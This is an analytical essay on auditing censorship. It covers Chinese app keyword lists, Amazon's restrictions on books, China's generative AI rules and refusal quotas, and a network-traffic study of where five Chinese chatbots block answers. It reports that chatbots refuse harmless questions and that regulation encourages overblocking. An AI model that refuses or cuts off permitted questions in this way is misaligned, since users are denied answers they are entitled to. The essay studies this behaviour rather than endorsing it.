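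Weibo and Sogou were probably responding to the same event, but a patient searching for the hospital's opening hours would have triggered only Weibo's rule. The precise reason for the blocking is still uncertain. Citizen Lab suggests that censors may have wanted to stop speculation about the cause of death, or that the authorities feared a public memorial at the hospital. Weibo also blocked searches combining "Jinping" and "assassination", which could refer either to rumours that Xi had Li killed or to calls to kill Xi.

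A rule that researchers discover just after an event may also be an old one they had never triggered before. An auditor who looked only for changes would have missed Bing's existing restrictions. The experiment found no notable new rules there, possibly because the existing ones were already so broad that Bing didn't need more.

Testing the same text repeatedly avoids some of this uncertainty. Ruan, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues (2020), in *The Intermingling of State and Private Companies*, tracked 531 keyword combinations related to the Communist Party's 2017 congress on WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. About a year later, 75.7 percent of them no longer triggered a block. Temporary pressure around the congress would explain why the blocks lapsed, but a general dislike of certain words would not.

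But WeChat also blocked neutral references to government policies and party ideas, which could have stopped messages supporting the government. Ruan and colleagues attribute this breadth to the state and private companies sharing the work of censorship, which can produce results the government may not have wanted.

### Different lists, similar subjects

*Every Rose Has Its Thorn*, by Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, compared the keyword lists of four Chinese video apps, which people use largely to broadcast karaoke, and found little overlap between companies. This suggests that the government did not give them all the same list. But the lists covered similar subjects, and all four included sexual content, party officials and Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement.

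Censorship is similarly uncoordinated in other systems. Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata studied more than 200 mobile games and concluded that no central or provincial authority controls how companies produce their keyword lists (*Measuring Decentralization of Chinese Keyword Censorship via Mobile Games*). Rambert, Weinberg and colleagues (2021) found that even the national firewall blocked only 8 percent of the keywords that chat apps censor (*Chinese Wall or Swiss Cheese*).

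Different lists might seem to suggest that the companies act on their own initiative. But a karaoke app has no obvious commercial reason to block Falun Gong. General state orders explain both the shared subjects and the different words. The government prohibits broad categories such as "disrupting social order and stability" and can fine companies or revoke their licences, and each company then has to guess which words to block. (Chinese AI providers now have comparable legal duties.)

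Batke and Edelson, in *Service-Level Censorship*, explain why the state benefits from not giving companies a complete list of what to block. A company could use such a list to excuse leaving up anything that was not on it. Because companies have to guess, cautious ones also block borderline material, and this incentive is behind collateral censorship.

The state does sometimes give specific orders. In August 2023, according to Batke and Edelson, the authorities told platforms to remove everything about a band called Slap and named several of its songs, but allowed content that criticised the band to stay online. Two companies' rules may therefore match because both followed the same order, or because of copying. The list in GuaGua, one of the video apps, almost exactly duplicated a list from around 2004 in the chat program Sina UC, with one keyword added. Both of GuaGua's founders had worked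 on that program or for its owner. The two lists are therefore not independent evidence of a state order, and GuaGua's list is weak evidence of what its founders themselves wanted to suppress.

### Sampling a filter and extracting its list

Most of this evidence comes from sample testing, in which researchers send text they suspect is forbidden and record what happens. They can only find rules that their samples trigger, which biases conclusions about the rules' purpose as well as their number. The second experiment in *Missing Links*, for example, was bound to find mostly subjects that other companies had already restricted.

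Researchers could avoid this problem with the four video apps, because the apps stored their keyword lists on the user's device or downloaded them to it. *Every Rose Has Its Thorn* reports 17,547 unique keywords that the researchers extracted from the apps. The lists included entries that few testers would have thought to try, such as a link to a competing video service.

Extraction also shows much more precisely when a rule was added or removed. The researchers checked for updates every hour and saw one app, YY, add the names of Chinese Christian songs on April 23, 2015 and remove them a week later. Sample testing could easily have missed those rules.

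The extracted lists also conflict with an influential theory about the purpose of Chinese censorship. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied deleted posts on 1,382 websites and argued that censors mainly target calls for collective action and often tolerate criticism of the government. The video apps' lists included terms related to both. This is strong evidence against extending the theory to all Chinese platforms, though it doesn't refute the theory for the websites King and colleagues studied, since deleting posts and filtering chat messages are different activities.

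An extracted list can also mislead, because a company may keep rules it no longer uses. The video app Sina Show downloaded a file of 2,709 keywords but used only 888 of them to censor messages. Researchers had to examine the app's code to find this out. They also found three other video apps that filtered messages on company servers, where outsiders cannot extract a list. Chatbot companies can run their filters the same way, in which case an outside auditor can only test samples.

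## Amazon's book restrictions: wrong matches that reveal a keyword filter

Amazon also keeps its filtering rules on its own servers, where researchers can't extract them. Knockel, Dałek and colleagues (*Banned Books*, 2026) studied the rules from outside by testing which products amazon.com, the US site, would ship abroad. They found 17,842 products that Amazon would not ship to at least one of four countries: the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Yemen. Some were Wi-Fi devices and car seats, which many countries regulate, but the most common category was books.

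The researchers did not control the product listings, so they couldn't remove words from a title and test the rest, as others had done with searches and emails. Their evidence about what triggers a block comes mainly from products that Amazon seems to have blocked by mistake.

### Restricted or merely out of stock

A shop can fail to deliver a book for many ordinary reasons. Comparing Amazon's UAE site with its US site wouldn't have helped much, because a book missing from the UAE site may just not sell there. Many missing books on one subject would suggest a restriction, but they wouldn't show whether Amazon had restricted any particular book.

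The researchers found a more direct test. Their program set the delivery location to a country such as Saudi Arabia and opened a product's page. If the product was unavailable, the program opened a second page listing offers from sellers who had it in stock and were willing to ship it there, then clicked every "Add to cart" button. If any click worked, the researchers counted the product as available. If every click failed, the program tried again a week later, and the researchers counted the product as restricted only if every click failed again. A shortage can't explain that result, because the second page listed only sellers with stock.

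An empty list of offers didn't show whether Amazon had restricted a product. The program found no offers in 749,404 of 851,513 cases (88 percent), where each case is one product unavailable in one country. Some of these products were probably restricted too. For example, Citizen Lab's *Banned Books* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports 29 blocked offers to ship *The Joy of Sex* to the UAE in the first test and none in a test some months later. All 29 sellers are unlikely to have independently stopped shipping there, so Amazon may have started hiding the offers.

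Many products on amazon.com don't ship abroad at all, so the program skipped any product that was unavailable in Canada, which has similar values and speech protections to the United States. This cut the number of unavailable products to test by more than 85 percent, but the study could not detect anything Amazon restricts in both Canada and the Middle East.

A cart button might also fail because of a glitch. Products with several offers allow a check, because if Amazon restricts a product, every seller's offer should fail. Among 46,039 products with more than one offer, the results conflicted for only 11, and for ten of those at least as many clicks worked as failed. Applying the same error rate to the 56,070 products with a single offer gives

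56,070 × 11 / 46,039 ≈ 13.4,

or 13 to 14 expected errors. This estimate covers only glitches that affect some sellers and not others. A fault that blocked every seller of a product, twice, a week apart, would look just like a restriction.

The researchers also deliberately excluded some failed offers. These carried a notice that the item could not be shipped to the chosen location, and the products didn't look like targets of religious or political censorship. Citizen Lab later traced many of them to Amazon's UK export store. The exclusion seems reasonable, but it leaves a sample that looks more like censorship than Amazon's shipping restrictions do as a whole.

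The product list came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Of the 796,081 books tested after the program began recording product categories, Amazon restricted 8,965, or 1.1 percent, in at least one of the four countries. That figure counts obscure books and bestsellers equally, and the study included no books in Arabic.

Customers had little chance of noticing any of this. Only 3 percent of the messages for restricted products in the UAE and Saudi Arabia mentioned the delivery location. The others described the product as "currently unavailable" or "temporarily out of stock", and none mentioned a law. Unlike many block pages, these messages therefore give no evidence of why Amazon restricted a product.

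### What a book is about and what its words suggest

To look for what triggered the restrictions, the researchers randomly selected 100 restricted products for the UAE and 100 for Saudi Arabia. Using each product's title and description, they labeled its actual subject and the subject a filter might infer from sensitive words in the listing. Both labels came from the same six categories: LGBTIQ, the occult, erotica, Christianity, health and wellness, and "other". If the labels differ, the restriction is probably overblocking.

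The table shows some of these mismatches, including a few from outside the random sample.

| Product | What it is | Likely trigger | Subject the word suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nietzsche's *Gay Science* | Philosophy | "gay" | LGBTIQ |
| Rainbow Mentos | Sweets | "rainbow" | LGBTIQ |
| Oracle database manuals | Software guides | "oracle" | The occult |
| *Klarissa Dreams Redux* | Poetry and other writing about an artist's paintings | "breast" or "nudes" | Erotica |
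| *Career Porn is a Waste of Life* | Criticism of working life in Japan | "porn" | Erotica |
| Car grease | Vehicle maintenance | "lubricant" | Sexual health |

*Gay Science* is especially good evidence because the researchers found no restrictions on Nietzsche's other books or on other works about nihilism. If Amazon had objected to Nietzsche or his ideas, it would presumably have restricted some of those too. The comparison is about as close to a minimal pair as existing products allow, though the books differ in more than one word.

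The Oracle manuals are also convincing evidence of a keyword filter, because there were many of them and they share only a word with fortune-telling. The rainbow products are weaker evidence, since some governments object to the rainbow as a symbol. Middle East Eye's *Amazon restricts LGBTQ goods in United Arab Emirates* mentions that Kuwait summoned a US diplomat over embassy posts that included a rainbow flag. A rule against rainbow-coloured goods could therefore be deliberate, though it seems very unlikely that anyone meant to block the sweets.

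*Klarissa Dreams Redux* is the study's example of a restricted book related to breast cancer. Its description calls the author a "breast cancer survivor" and also mentions nudes, so the researchers couldn't tell which word triggered the restriction.

Books about Christianity were the hardest group to label. Many of the restricted titles, such as *Get Thee Behind Me, Satan*, mention demons or the devil, and the researchers concluded that rules against the occult had caught them. But many Middle Eastern countries ban Christian proselytising, so a rule against some Christian books is also plausible. Testing similar Christian books that never mention the devil would help separate the two explanations.

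A more general weakness of the labelling is that the researchers already knew Amazon had restricted all 200 products, and someone looking for a suspicious word in a long description can often find one. Labelling a random sample of unrestricted products in the same way would have shown how often such words turn up by chance, but the paper reports no such comparison.

### What the errors say about the mechanism

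For individual sellers to be responsible, a possibility Knockel and colleagues considered, they would have had to agree almost perfectly on which products not to send to which country, even while offering to ship them there. Publishers' licences could explain why every seller of a book is blocked, but they depend on who owns the rights in a territory, not on whether a title contains "gay", and they don't apply to sweets. Someone at Amazon who looked at each product would be unlikely to mistake a database manual for a book on divination.

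Correct restrictions are much less useful than wrong ones for separating these explanations. A human reviewer, a keyword filter and a trained classifier would all block a guide to tarot, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. A blocked Oracle software manual is much more likely under a system that reacts to words. The same reasoning applies to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which stopped in the middle of unrelated tasks when certain personal names came up.

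However, Citizen Lab could not find any set of keywords that fully accounted for what Amazon restricted and what it allowed. In August 2024, for example, customers in both the UAE and Saudi Arabia could order *This Book Is Gay* and *Not All That Glitters: An LGBT Literary Fiction Novel*. A classifier that used context might allow some books with "gay" in the title, but it should have caught these two, which are openly about LGBTIQ subjects.

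Amazon's system may sometimes fail to enforce its rules. The company had announced that it was suspending shipments to Russia and Belarus, yet the researchers found several products they could still send there, including seafood-flavoured cat toothpaste. A rule against the word "gay" could have similar gaps. There is strong evidence that the system is too sensitive to certain words, but it is less certain whether those words are on a list or a classifier learned to react to them.

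Amazon's separate UAE site provides better evidence of exact matching. A search there for "lgbt" returned nothing, while "lgbt bracelet" returned results, none of which mentioned LGBT. A few listings on the site contained the spellings "L.G.B.T." or "L G B T", which a filter matching only the unbroken string would miss. This doesn't prove that the shipping restrictions on the US site work the same way.

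### One list for thirteen countries

In May and June 2024, Knockel and colleagues tested a random sample of 1,000 of the restricted products in all 239 regions to which Amazon ships. They measured the distance between two regions as the share of products with different results, so two regions that differed on 50 products would be 0.05 apart. A clustering program then grouped the regions that were closest together.

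The largest cluster had 195 members and showed little sign of the censorship found in the Middle East. Another contained 13 countries: Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Jordan, Egypt, Bahrain, Oman, Kuwait, Lebanon, Brunei, Papua New Guinea, the Maldives, Zambia and Seychelles. The UAE formed its own cluster and had more censorship than any other region. The remaining clusters reflected shipping problems, such as the difficulty of reaching remote islands, the war in Ukraine, and suspended deliveries to Russia and Belarus.

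To find out how much these clusters explain, the researchers compared two models. One predicted the same average pattern of availability for every region, and the other gave each of nine clusters its own pattern. Using the sum of squared errors,

R² = 1 − (error with nine patterns / error with one pattern) = 0.839.

The nine patterns removed 83.9 percent of the error. Such a good fit would be surprising if millions of sellers were making their own decisions. But the figure doesn't measure censorship, because it also includes differences caused by distance and war, and the researchers tested the clusters on the same data they used to form them.

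The 13 countries share a set of restricted books, which is more specific evidence of central control. Censors who work separately tend to produce different lists even when they have similar aims, as Knockel and colleagues found with Chinese mobile games. The researchers infer that Amazon assigns regions to one of three censorship lists, which takes less work than writing rules for each country.

But Amazon's system must include more than three lists. The test used only products that Amazon had restricted in the Middle East, so it could not detect censorship with other aims. China was in the cluster of 195, but when Citizen Lab manually checked some products likely to be restricted there, Amazon would not ship *The Tiananmen Papers* or a "Free Tibet" bumper sticker.

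Shared lists spread overblocking in two ways. If a filter wrongly adds a philosophy book to the list, customers in 13 countries may lose access to it. The list can also restrict a subject in a country where no law requires the restriction. Seychelles decriminalised sex between men in 2016 and passed hate-crime legislation protecting LGBTIQ people in 2024, but Amazon still restricted LGBTIQ books there.

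An auditor who tested only Seychelles could easily misread the results, which would look just like deliberate topic suppression. Whoever wrote the list probably did intend the restriction, but that doesn't show that anyone chose it for Seychelles. The comparison with other countries makes it more likely that Amazon put Seychelles on a list written mainly for somewhere else.

### The retest after disclosure

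Citizen Lab (2024) reported its findings to Amazon in a letter on October 23, 2024. It asked whether government agencies had told Amazon what to restrict, which laws or policies applied to LGBTIQ products, and how the company kept its rules from catching products by mistake. Amazon had not replied when the first report came out a month later. It also did not respond when Index on Censorship requested comment for *Book censorship is rife on Amazon.com* (2024).

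In July and August 2025, Knockel and colleagues retested all 17,842 products in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, this time with Canada as a control. The cart test no longer worked, because Amazon appeared to have stopped listing offers that customers couldn't add to their carts. They instead looked at the 9,938 products that were available in Canada but unavailable in the UAE or Saudi Arabia. For each country and each type of availability message, they drew 100 products at random and compared each product's actual subject with the subject its words suggested.

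Products marked "temporarily out of stock" turned out to be on back-order, so Amazon was no longer restricting them. In a sample of these products, 47 percent were false positives, meaning that their words suggested a sensitive subject they weren't about. Among products still marked as not shippable, 11 percent were false positives. Amazon therefore seems to have been more likely to lift restrictions on wrong matches than on products that were about the restricted subjects.

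These percentages describe two groups of products in 2025, so they don't mean that Amazon's error rate fell from 47 to 11 percent. Products that Amazon had released and that were in stock in both countries weren't sampled. The denominator for the 11 percent also includes products restricted for mundane regulatory reasons, so the error rate among censored books alone could be higher. Many errors probably remain. According to the paper, the vast majority of the 9,938 products were marked as not shippable. If 9,000 were, an 11 percent error rate would mean about 990 wrongly restricted products.

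The researchers say they cannot conclusively link the improvements to their letter. At least one correction came before the letter, since *Gay Science* was already available in the UAE when they tested it in May and June 2024. In Saudi Arabia, the book had gone from five blocked offers to no visible offers, which could mean that Amazon was hiding them or that the sellers had stopped making them.

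### What a correction says about intent

As with the repairs to China's DNS filter, the pattern of corrections suggests that Amazon never meant to restrict books like *Gay Science*. If the company had relaxed its rules for a general reason, such as a change in the law, it would probably have released books about LGBTIQ subjects at a similar rate. But a better filter, complaints from sellers or embarrassing publicity could have led to the same corrections, and none of these would explain why Amazon had the rules.

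A restriction is harder to call accidental if it remains after researchers have told the company about it specifically. Apple's engraving service is a clearer example than Amazon. Citizen Lab's *Engrave Condition* (2022) retested the service six months after a first report on its keyword filter and found that Apple had dropped its Chinese political censorship in Taiwan but kept it in Hong Kong. Apple could evidently remove the filter in one place, so keeping it in the other looks like a choice. Quite possibly, nobody has looked at most of Amazon's remaining wrong matches.

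The best evidence of why Amazon restricts LGBTIQ products comes from outside the audit. Washington Examiner's *Amazon restricts LGBT product sales in UAE after government pressure* recounts that, according to documents seen by the *New York Times*, the UAE government gave Amazon a deadline in 2022 to restrict such products or face penalties. Amazon hid the results for more than 150 search terms, and a spokeswoman said it had to comply with local laws. This makes government pressure a very plausible reason for the shipping restrictions too, but Middle East Eye understood that the search restrictions applied only to the UAE site, and the documents provide no evidence about Saudi Arabia or Zambia.

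The books Amazon removed in 2022 included *Bad Feminist*, by Roxane Gay. A filter for the word "gay" would match her surname, though Amazon may have removed the book for its content. UAE law criminalises importing books about magic, which also gives Amazon a reason to restrict books on the occult. Some of the wrongly blocked books may therefore be cases of collateral censorship.

Knockel and colleagues could not explain why Amazon restricted some products. The best known of these is a title they call "Malala Yousafzai's *She Persisted*", which Amazon restricted in both the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The product link in Citizen Lab's *Banned Books* (2025), a PDF edition of the earlier report, leads to a children's biography in the *She Persisted* series. Kirkus Reviews' *Malala Yousafzai* lists Aisha Saeed as the author, so Yousafzai, the Pakistani campaigner for girls' education, is the subject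 of the book, not its writer.

The researchers thought the book might be politically sensitive, but other Yousafzai titles were available in both countries, so neither her name alone nor a general ban on her as a subject is likely to explain the restriction. Amazon might have restricted this book on purpose, or a word in its listing might have matched a rule aimed at something else. Testing the other books in the series would be a sensible next step. If Amazon restricted those too, the cause would more likely be something the series has in common, such as a phrase in every description.

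## China's rules for generative AI: written evidence of what should be refused

Internal documents helped explain Amazon's LGBTIQ restrictions, and for Chinese chatbots much of that kind of evidence is public. Regulators have published the kinds of content that AI companies must prevent, and standards for how often a chatbot should refuse certain questions and answer others. An auditor can't establish what the rule-makers intended by collecting refusals, but these texts are evidence of it. They are weaker evidence of what any particular company has built.

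### The law and the filing system

The main rules are China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued them jointly with six other agencies, and they took effect on August 15, 2023. They cover services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. A company that develops a model without offering it to the mainland public is exempt.

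Article 4 prohibits inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the nation's image, promoting separatism, and spreading pornography or false information, among other things. It doesn't name any person or event. Some of these categories are fairly clear, but almost any criticism of China could count as harming its image.

Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, so a company can't simply blame the user who asked for it. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating or transmitting it, correct the model through further training, and report the matter to the authorities. Companies therefore have a legal reason to use both filters and training, and an auditor can't tell from the law alone which produced a refusal.

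Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file with the regulator. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice about newly filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), companies had filed 1,245 services by October 31, 2026. Another 955 applications that directly use an already filed model had gone through a simpler registration with local regulators.

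Each application must display the name and filing number of the model it uses. This helps auditors because five applications that give the same refusal may all run on one model, in which case they are closer to one observation than five.

### What the technical standards require

The law is too general to test a chatbot against. The details first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), a technical document from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. A company that files a service should assess it against this document and submit the results.

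The successor is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, published as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) and in effect since November 1, 2025. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud company helped draft it, so they almost certainly know what it contains.

Both documents list 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover matters such as trade secrets, privacy and unreliable medical information. Companies are supposed to build a keyword library and three banks of test questions. The figures are the same in both documents:

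| What the company builds | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Test and pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 200 for each "core socialist values" risk, 100 for each discrimination risk | None; weekly updates |
| General test questions | 2,000 | All 31 risks | At least 1,000 drawn at random; at least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 values and discrimination risks | At least 300 drawn at random; at least 95% refused |
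| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 20 for each of 13 subjects | At least 300 drawn at random; at most 5% refused |

The 13 subjects in the last row include China's political system, ethnicity, history, "heroic martyrs", gender and health. The standard evidently isn't meant to make chatbots refuse everything about Chinese politics. If a chatbot declines to explain what the National People's Congress is, it is probably refusing a question it is meant to answer.

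The minimum numbers of keywords for the individual risks add up to only 8 × 200 + 9 × 100 = 2,500, so a company can choose which risks the other 7,500 relate to. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on a May 2024 draft, concludes that political censorship is the main concern, since the keyword library and the refusal questions need to cover only the first two categories. That is a reasonable reading, but the "core socialist values" category also includes violence, pornography and false information, so a Chinese chatbot's refusal can follow from these rules without being political.

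It is less clear how binding the figures are. In TC260-003, the pass marks are requirements, but the minimum sizes are only recommendations, and missing a recommendation doesn't affect an assessment's overall result. The 2025 standard is itself voluntary, as the "T" in its number indicates, and it moves the sizes and the two refusal rates to an appendix that is "for reference". The English translation of this appendix uses "shall" in several places where the Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), has no equivalent word. The main text does require a chatbot to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others.

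Companies probably can't ignore the figures. Bit Wise explains that companies give the authorities their keyword lists and test questions when they apply, and that the authorities also run their own tests before a service launches. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, advises developers to reach a refusal rate of at least 97 percent instead of 95, because provincial regulators often expect higher scores than the standard requires. Bit Wise mentions no similar pressure to go below the 5 percent limit on wrongful refusals. However, an anonymous technology worker cited in the explainer thinks companies can conceal some violations, at least in their training data.

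### What the standards mean for an audit

China's rules require companies to filter all their training data for illegal content and forbid them to use any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". If a Chinese model doesn't know about a protest, this filtering may have been intended to keep it from knowing, so the model's ignorance doesn't necessarily rule out deliberate suppression.

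Companies must also check what users type, using keywords, classifiers or similar methods, and suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. TC260-003 set the threshold at three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets companies choose the number, but they have to announce it. If an auditor sends ten sensitive questions and then a harmless control from the same account, the control may fail because of the earlier questions. Sending the controls first, or from a separate account, avoids this problem.

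The keyword library also changes weekly, so two chatbots tested a month apart may have used quite different lists. Companies can also use the library to clean training data and score the model's answers, so a keyword in it isn't necessarily blocked when users type it.

The 2025 standard may make some keyword lists easier to obtain. A model that runs on the user's device must have a security module that checks its output with a keyword library or similar technology, and the device must download updates to the library. Researchers have extracted keyword lists from Chinese video apps on users' devices, and they could try the same with these models, although a company might encrypt the file. Three of the services filed in September and October 2026 run on phones.

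### Fifty harmless refusals per thousand

A limit of 5 percent allows

0.05 × 1,000 = 50

refusals for every thousand questions that the chatbot should answer. In the smallest permitted test, with 300 questions, it allows 15. The regulators therefore expected some overblocking and put a number on how much they would tolerate.

The test enforces the limit only roughly. If the questions are independent, a model that would refuse 6 percent of harmless questions like those in the bank still has about a 28 percent chance of passing by refusing 15 or fewer out of 300. Companies normally run these tests themselves, so they can also adjust a model that fails and test it again.

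A bigger weakness is that the limit applies to the average across all subjects. A bank of 500 questions needs only 20 about heroic martyrs. A model that refused all 20 and answered everything else would have a refusal rate of 4 percent. A random draw of 300 questions would include 12 of the 20 on average, and the model would pass roughly 95 percent of the time. A company could block a required subject completely and still meet a standard that was supposed to make models answer questions about it.

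The 5 percent also isn't an estimate of how often ordinary users meet a wrongful refusal. Most people ask about things like recipes or homework, which are much further from the forbidden subjects than the questions in the bank, so their rate is probably lower. For harmless questions very close to a forbidden subject, the rate could be far higher. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by a research institute in Slovakia, points out that the harmless test questions are unpublished and that the companies most likely write them. A company could choose easy ones and pass while its chatbot over-refuses questions on neighbouring subjects. (CEIAS describes the harmless questions as part of the 2,000-question bank, but the standards put them in a separate one.)

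The rules might also have effects that the refusal rates don't measure. An answer to one of the 2,000 general questions passes if it contains none of the 31 risks, so both a refusal and a recital of the official position could pass. TC260-003 also included a provision for companies to check users' input to steer the model towards "positive" content, which would produce slanted answers instead of refusals. The 2025 standard dropped this provision.

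### The leaked labels

Published rules give little idea of how anyone recognises a sensitive subject in practice. Some evidence comes from a dataset that Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) gives its size as 300 gigabytes and 133,000 items.

China Media Project (2025) analysed a small part of it. Each item pairs an article with the same instruction, which tells a language model to act as a data annotator for "public sentiment management" and put the article into one of 38 categories. The categories include culture and sports, but three are marked as the highest priority: military information, social developments and current affairs. Taiwan's political situation is the only specific example in the 38 descriptions.

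The instruction sorts articles by subject, regardless of whether they are accurate or favourable to the government. The military items included both a friendly bulletin about Chinese and Indian soldiers and a since-deleted article calling the region around North Korea a "powder keg". A system like this could find a sensitive subject in a text that contains no listed keyword. It could also make mistakes that a keyword list wouldn't. For example, articles about officials sentenced for corruption ended up in two different categories.

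The dataset is much weaker evidence about chatbots. Global Voices discusses it right after explaining that Chinese companies train their models to censor themselves, but the dataset's instruction is to label news articles, with no mention of refusing a user's question. The labels may never have led to anything being removed. Their stated purpose is "public opinion monitoring services", and the companies that sell such services have worked for corporate brands as well as local governments.

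The dataset's maker is also unknown. China Media Project could not confirm that the data came from Baidu, or determine whether a company or a regulator had devised the categories. Baidu rents out cloud servers, so the data could have belonged to a customer. Baidu's chatbot returned a category as intended when China Media Project gave it the instruction, but the same instruction also works in DeepSeek, so the result doesn't point to Baidu in particular.

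### From a legal duty to a particular refusal

The published rules make it much more likely that Chinese companies deliberately suppress some subjects. An auditor who knew nothing about Chinese law might initially consider a safety filter or a technical fault just as likely to explain a refusal. The rules raise the prior odds that refusals in general are deliberate, but an auditor can conclude much less from them about any one refusal.

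Chatbots refused the phrase "Jiangyou police" after the protests in Jiangyou, but neither the Interim Measures nor the standards mention the city. An official may have told the companies to block the subject, their own staff may have added the phrase during a weekly update, or a classifier may have linked it to social instability without anyone having thought about the city. The rules make all three explanations more likely, so they don't help much in choosing between them.

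Batke and Edelson count a company's restriction as censorship only if the government asked for it, formally or informally, and could punish the company for not complying. A ban on discussing the protests would probably meet this definition even without a specific order, because Article 4 requires companies to prevent content that undermines social stability. The definition less clearly covers a refusal to give out the police station's phone number, because the government presumably never asked companies to withhold it.

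Refusals like that one may be collateral censorship, which needs no order. As a hypothetical case, suppose a forbidden answer costs a company 1,000 times as much as a needless refusal. If *p* is the probability that answering a request would produce forbidden content, the company does better to refuse whenever

*p* × 1,000 > (1 − *p*) × 1, or *p* > 1/1,001.

It should therefore refuse a request that is 99.8 percent certain to be harmless. The real ratio is unknown, but under the Interim Measures, regulators can suspend a service and providers can face criminal charges. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, lists a January 2026 appeal hearing in China's first criminal conviction of an AI service provider, which concerned pornographic content.

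Enforcement also seems to focus on illegal material that platforms fail to block. In 2020, according to Batke and Edelson, the Cyberspace Administration commissioned an automated system that would post such material on commercial platforms and record how they responded. A platform that blocked far too much would do well on this test.

Companies do have reasons to limit refusals. Users may leave a chatbot that keeps refusing them, and regulators can reject one that exceeds the 5 percent limit. Batke and Edelson cite research by Blake Miller, who found that Chinese social media platforms sometimes disobey censorship directives to keep users engaged. The penalties still make overblocking likely, but the rules aren't enough to predict how much any one company will overblock.

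The Interim Measures apply only to services for the mainland public, so an auditor can test the same model on a mainland service and on a server abroad. Batke and Edelson report that Chinese chatbots give more censored answers on servers in China, although some models remain censored everywhere. If the model refuses only on the mainland service, Chinese law is a likely reason, but a filter that the company installed to comply with the law could still have blocked the question by mistake.

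## Five Chinese chatbot services: where in the system an answer is stopped

Ablove and colleagues found that they could tell whether a filter or the model's training had produced a refusal by examining the web traffic of five services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao (made by ByteDance), Kimi (Moonshot AI) and Qwen (Alibaba). The refusal on the screen doesn't show this, but the services sent the researchers' browser much more than the page displayed, including large parts of answers that they then withheld.

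The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to compile 80 potentially sensitive questions. They put each question into English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, which made 240 queries. Between March 9 and 16, 2025, they sent every query to each of the five services five times, for a total of 6,000 requests. A program typed the queries into the services' ordinary websites with web search enabled. It opened a new chat for each query so that earlier questions couldn't affect the answer. The researchers ran at most one round per service per day, so each service received the same query on five different days.

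### What reaches the browser

A chatbot's answer travels to the browser in small pieces, which the page displays as they arrive. The researchers decrypted the traffic to and from their own browser and recorded every piece. This is still a black-box audit, because they had no access to the companies' servers.

The slides by Ablove and colleagues follow one request to Qwen, "Tell me about mass surveillance in China." The server first sent search results, including pages from Wikipedia and Human Rights Watch, and then an answer, a few words at a time, about the monitoring of Muslims in Xinjiang and the cameras in Chinese cities. The error code "data_inspection_failed" interrupted the answer mid-sentence, and the user was left with a warning about inappropriate output. Qwen's model could answer the question and had not refused.

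The order in which the pieces arrive shows where the stop happened:

| Stage of the stop | What the browser receives | Services |
|---|---|---|
| Input | An error or a stock sentence, with no search results and no answer | All five (Baidu-Chat only once) |
| Before the search results | The planned search terms, then nothing more | Baidu-Chat |
| After the search results | The search results, then an error or a stock refusal | Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Kimi |
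| Output | Part or all of an answer, which the service then cuts off, replaces or hides | All five |

Web search makes it harder to tell what triggers a block, because the pages a service finds may contain forbidden material that the user never mentioned. DeepSeek answered 88 percent of requests when it skipped the search and only 22 percent when it completed one. This difference may be due to the search results or to the requests themselves. DeepSeek completed a search for only about 15 percent of the requests that passed the input stage, and those may have been the most sensitive ones.

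### Filter codes and refusals written by the model

A DeepSeek input block looks like any other short reply on the page, but in the network traffic it is labelled "content_filter", whereas a normal answer ends with "stop". DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, the company's current guide for developers, explains that "content_filter" means a filtering policy withheld the output. Other labels cover answers that grew too long, interruptions and a shortage of computing capacity. If DeepSeek applies its labels correctly, "content_filter" rules out a technical failure, a gap in the model's knowledge and a refusal by the model itself. Kimi and Qwen send similar codes, and the code on Qwen's chat site also shows whether the block happened at the input or output stage.

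A refusal written by the model arrives as a complete answer with no such code. The researchers list five stock refusals of this kind, which appeared 57 times in total. DeepSeek's model used one of them 36 times. Noels and colleagues got much the same apology when they asked about Liu Xiaobo. Their working rule treats text repeated word for word as a sign of a filter, but the traffic suggests that this apology comes from the model.

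The evidence is less direct for the other two services. Doubao sends no filter code, so the researchers counted a block when a stock apology appeared with a pop-up suggesting another subject. Baidu-Chat often sent a complete answer but displayed only the beginning. In one case, the page showed one favourable sentence about Mao's Cultural Revolution and hid several more paragraphs. The researchers ruled out a slow browser because Baidu-Chat cut off its answers to certain questions in run after run. That is a reasonable inference, but 396 of Baidu-Chat's 504 blocks, the highest count in the study, were output blocks, so that count depends largely on the study's least explicit signal.

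### How much each service blocked

The table gives the number of queries that each service blocked in at least one of the five runs.

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

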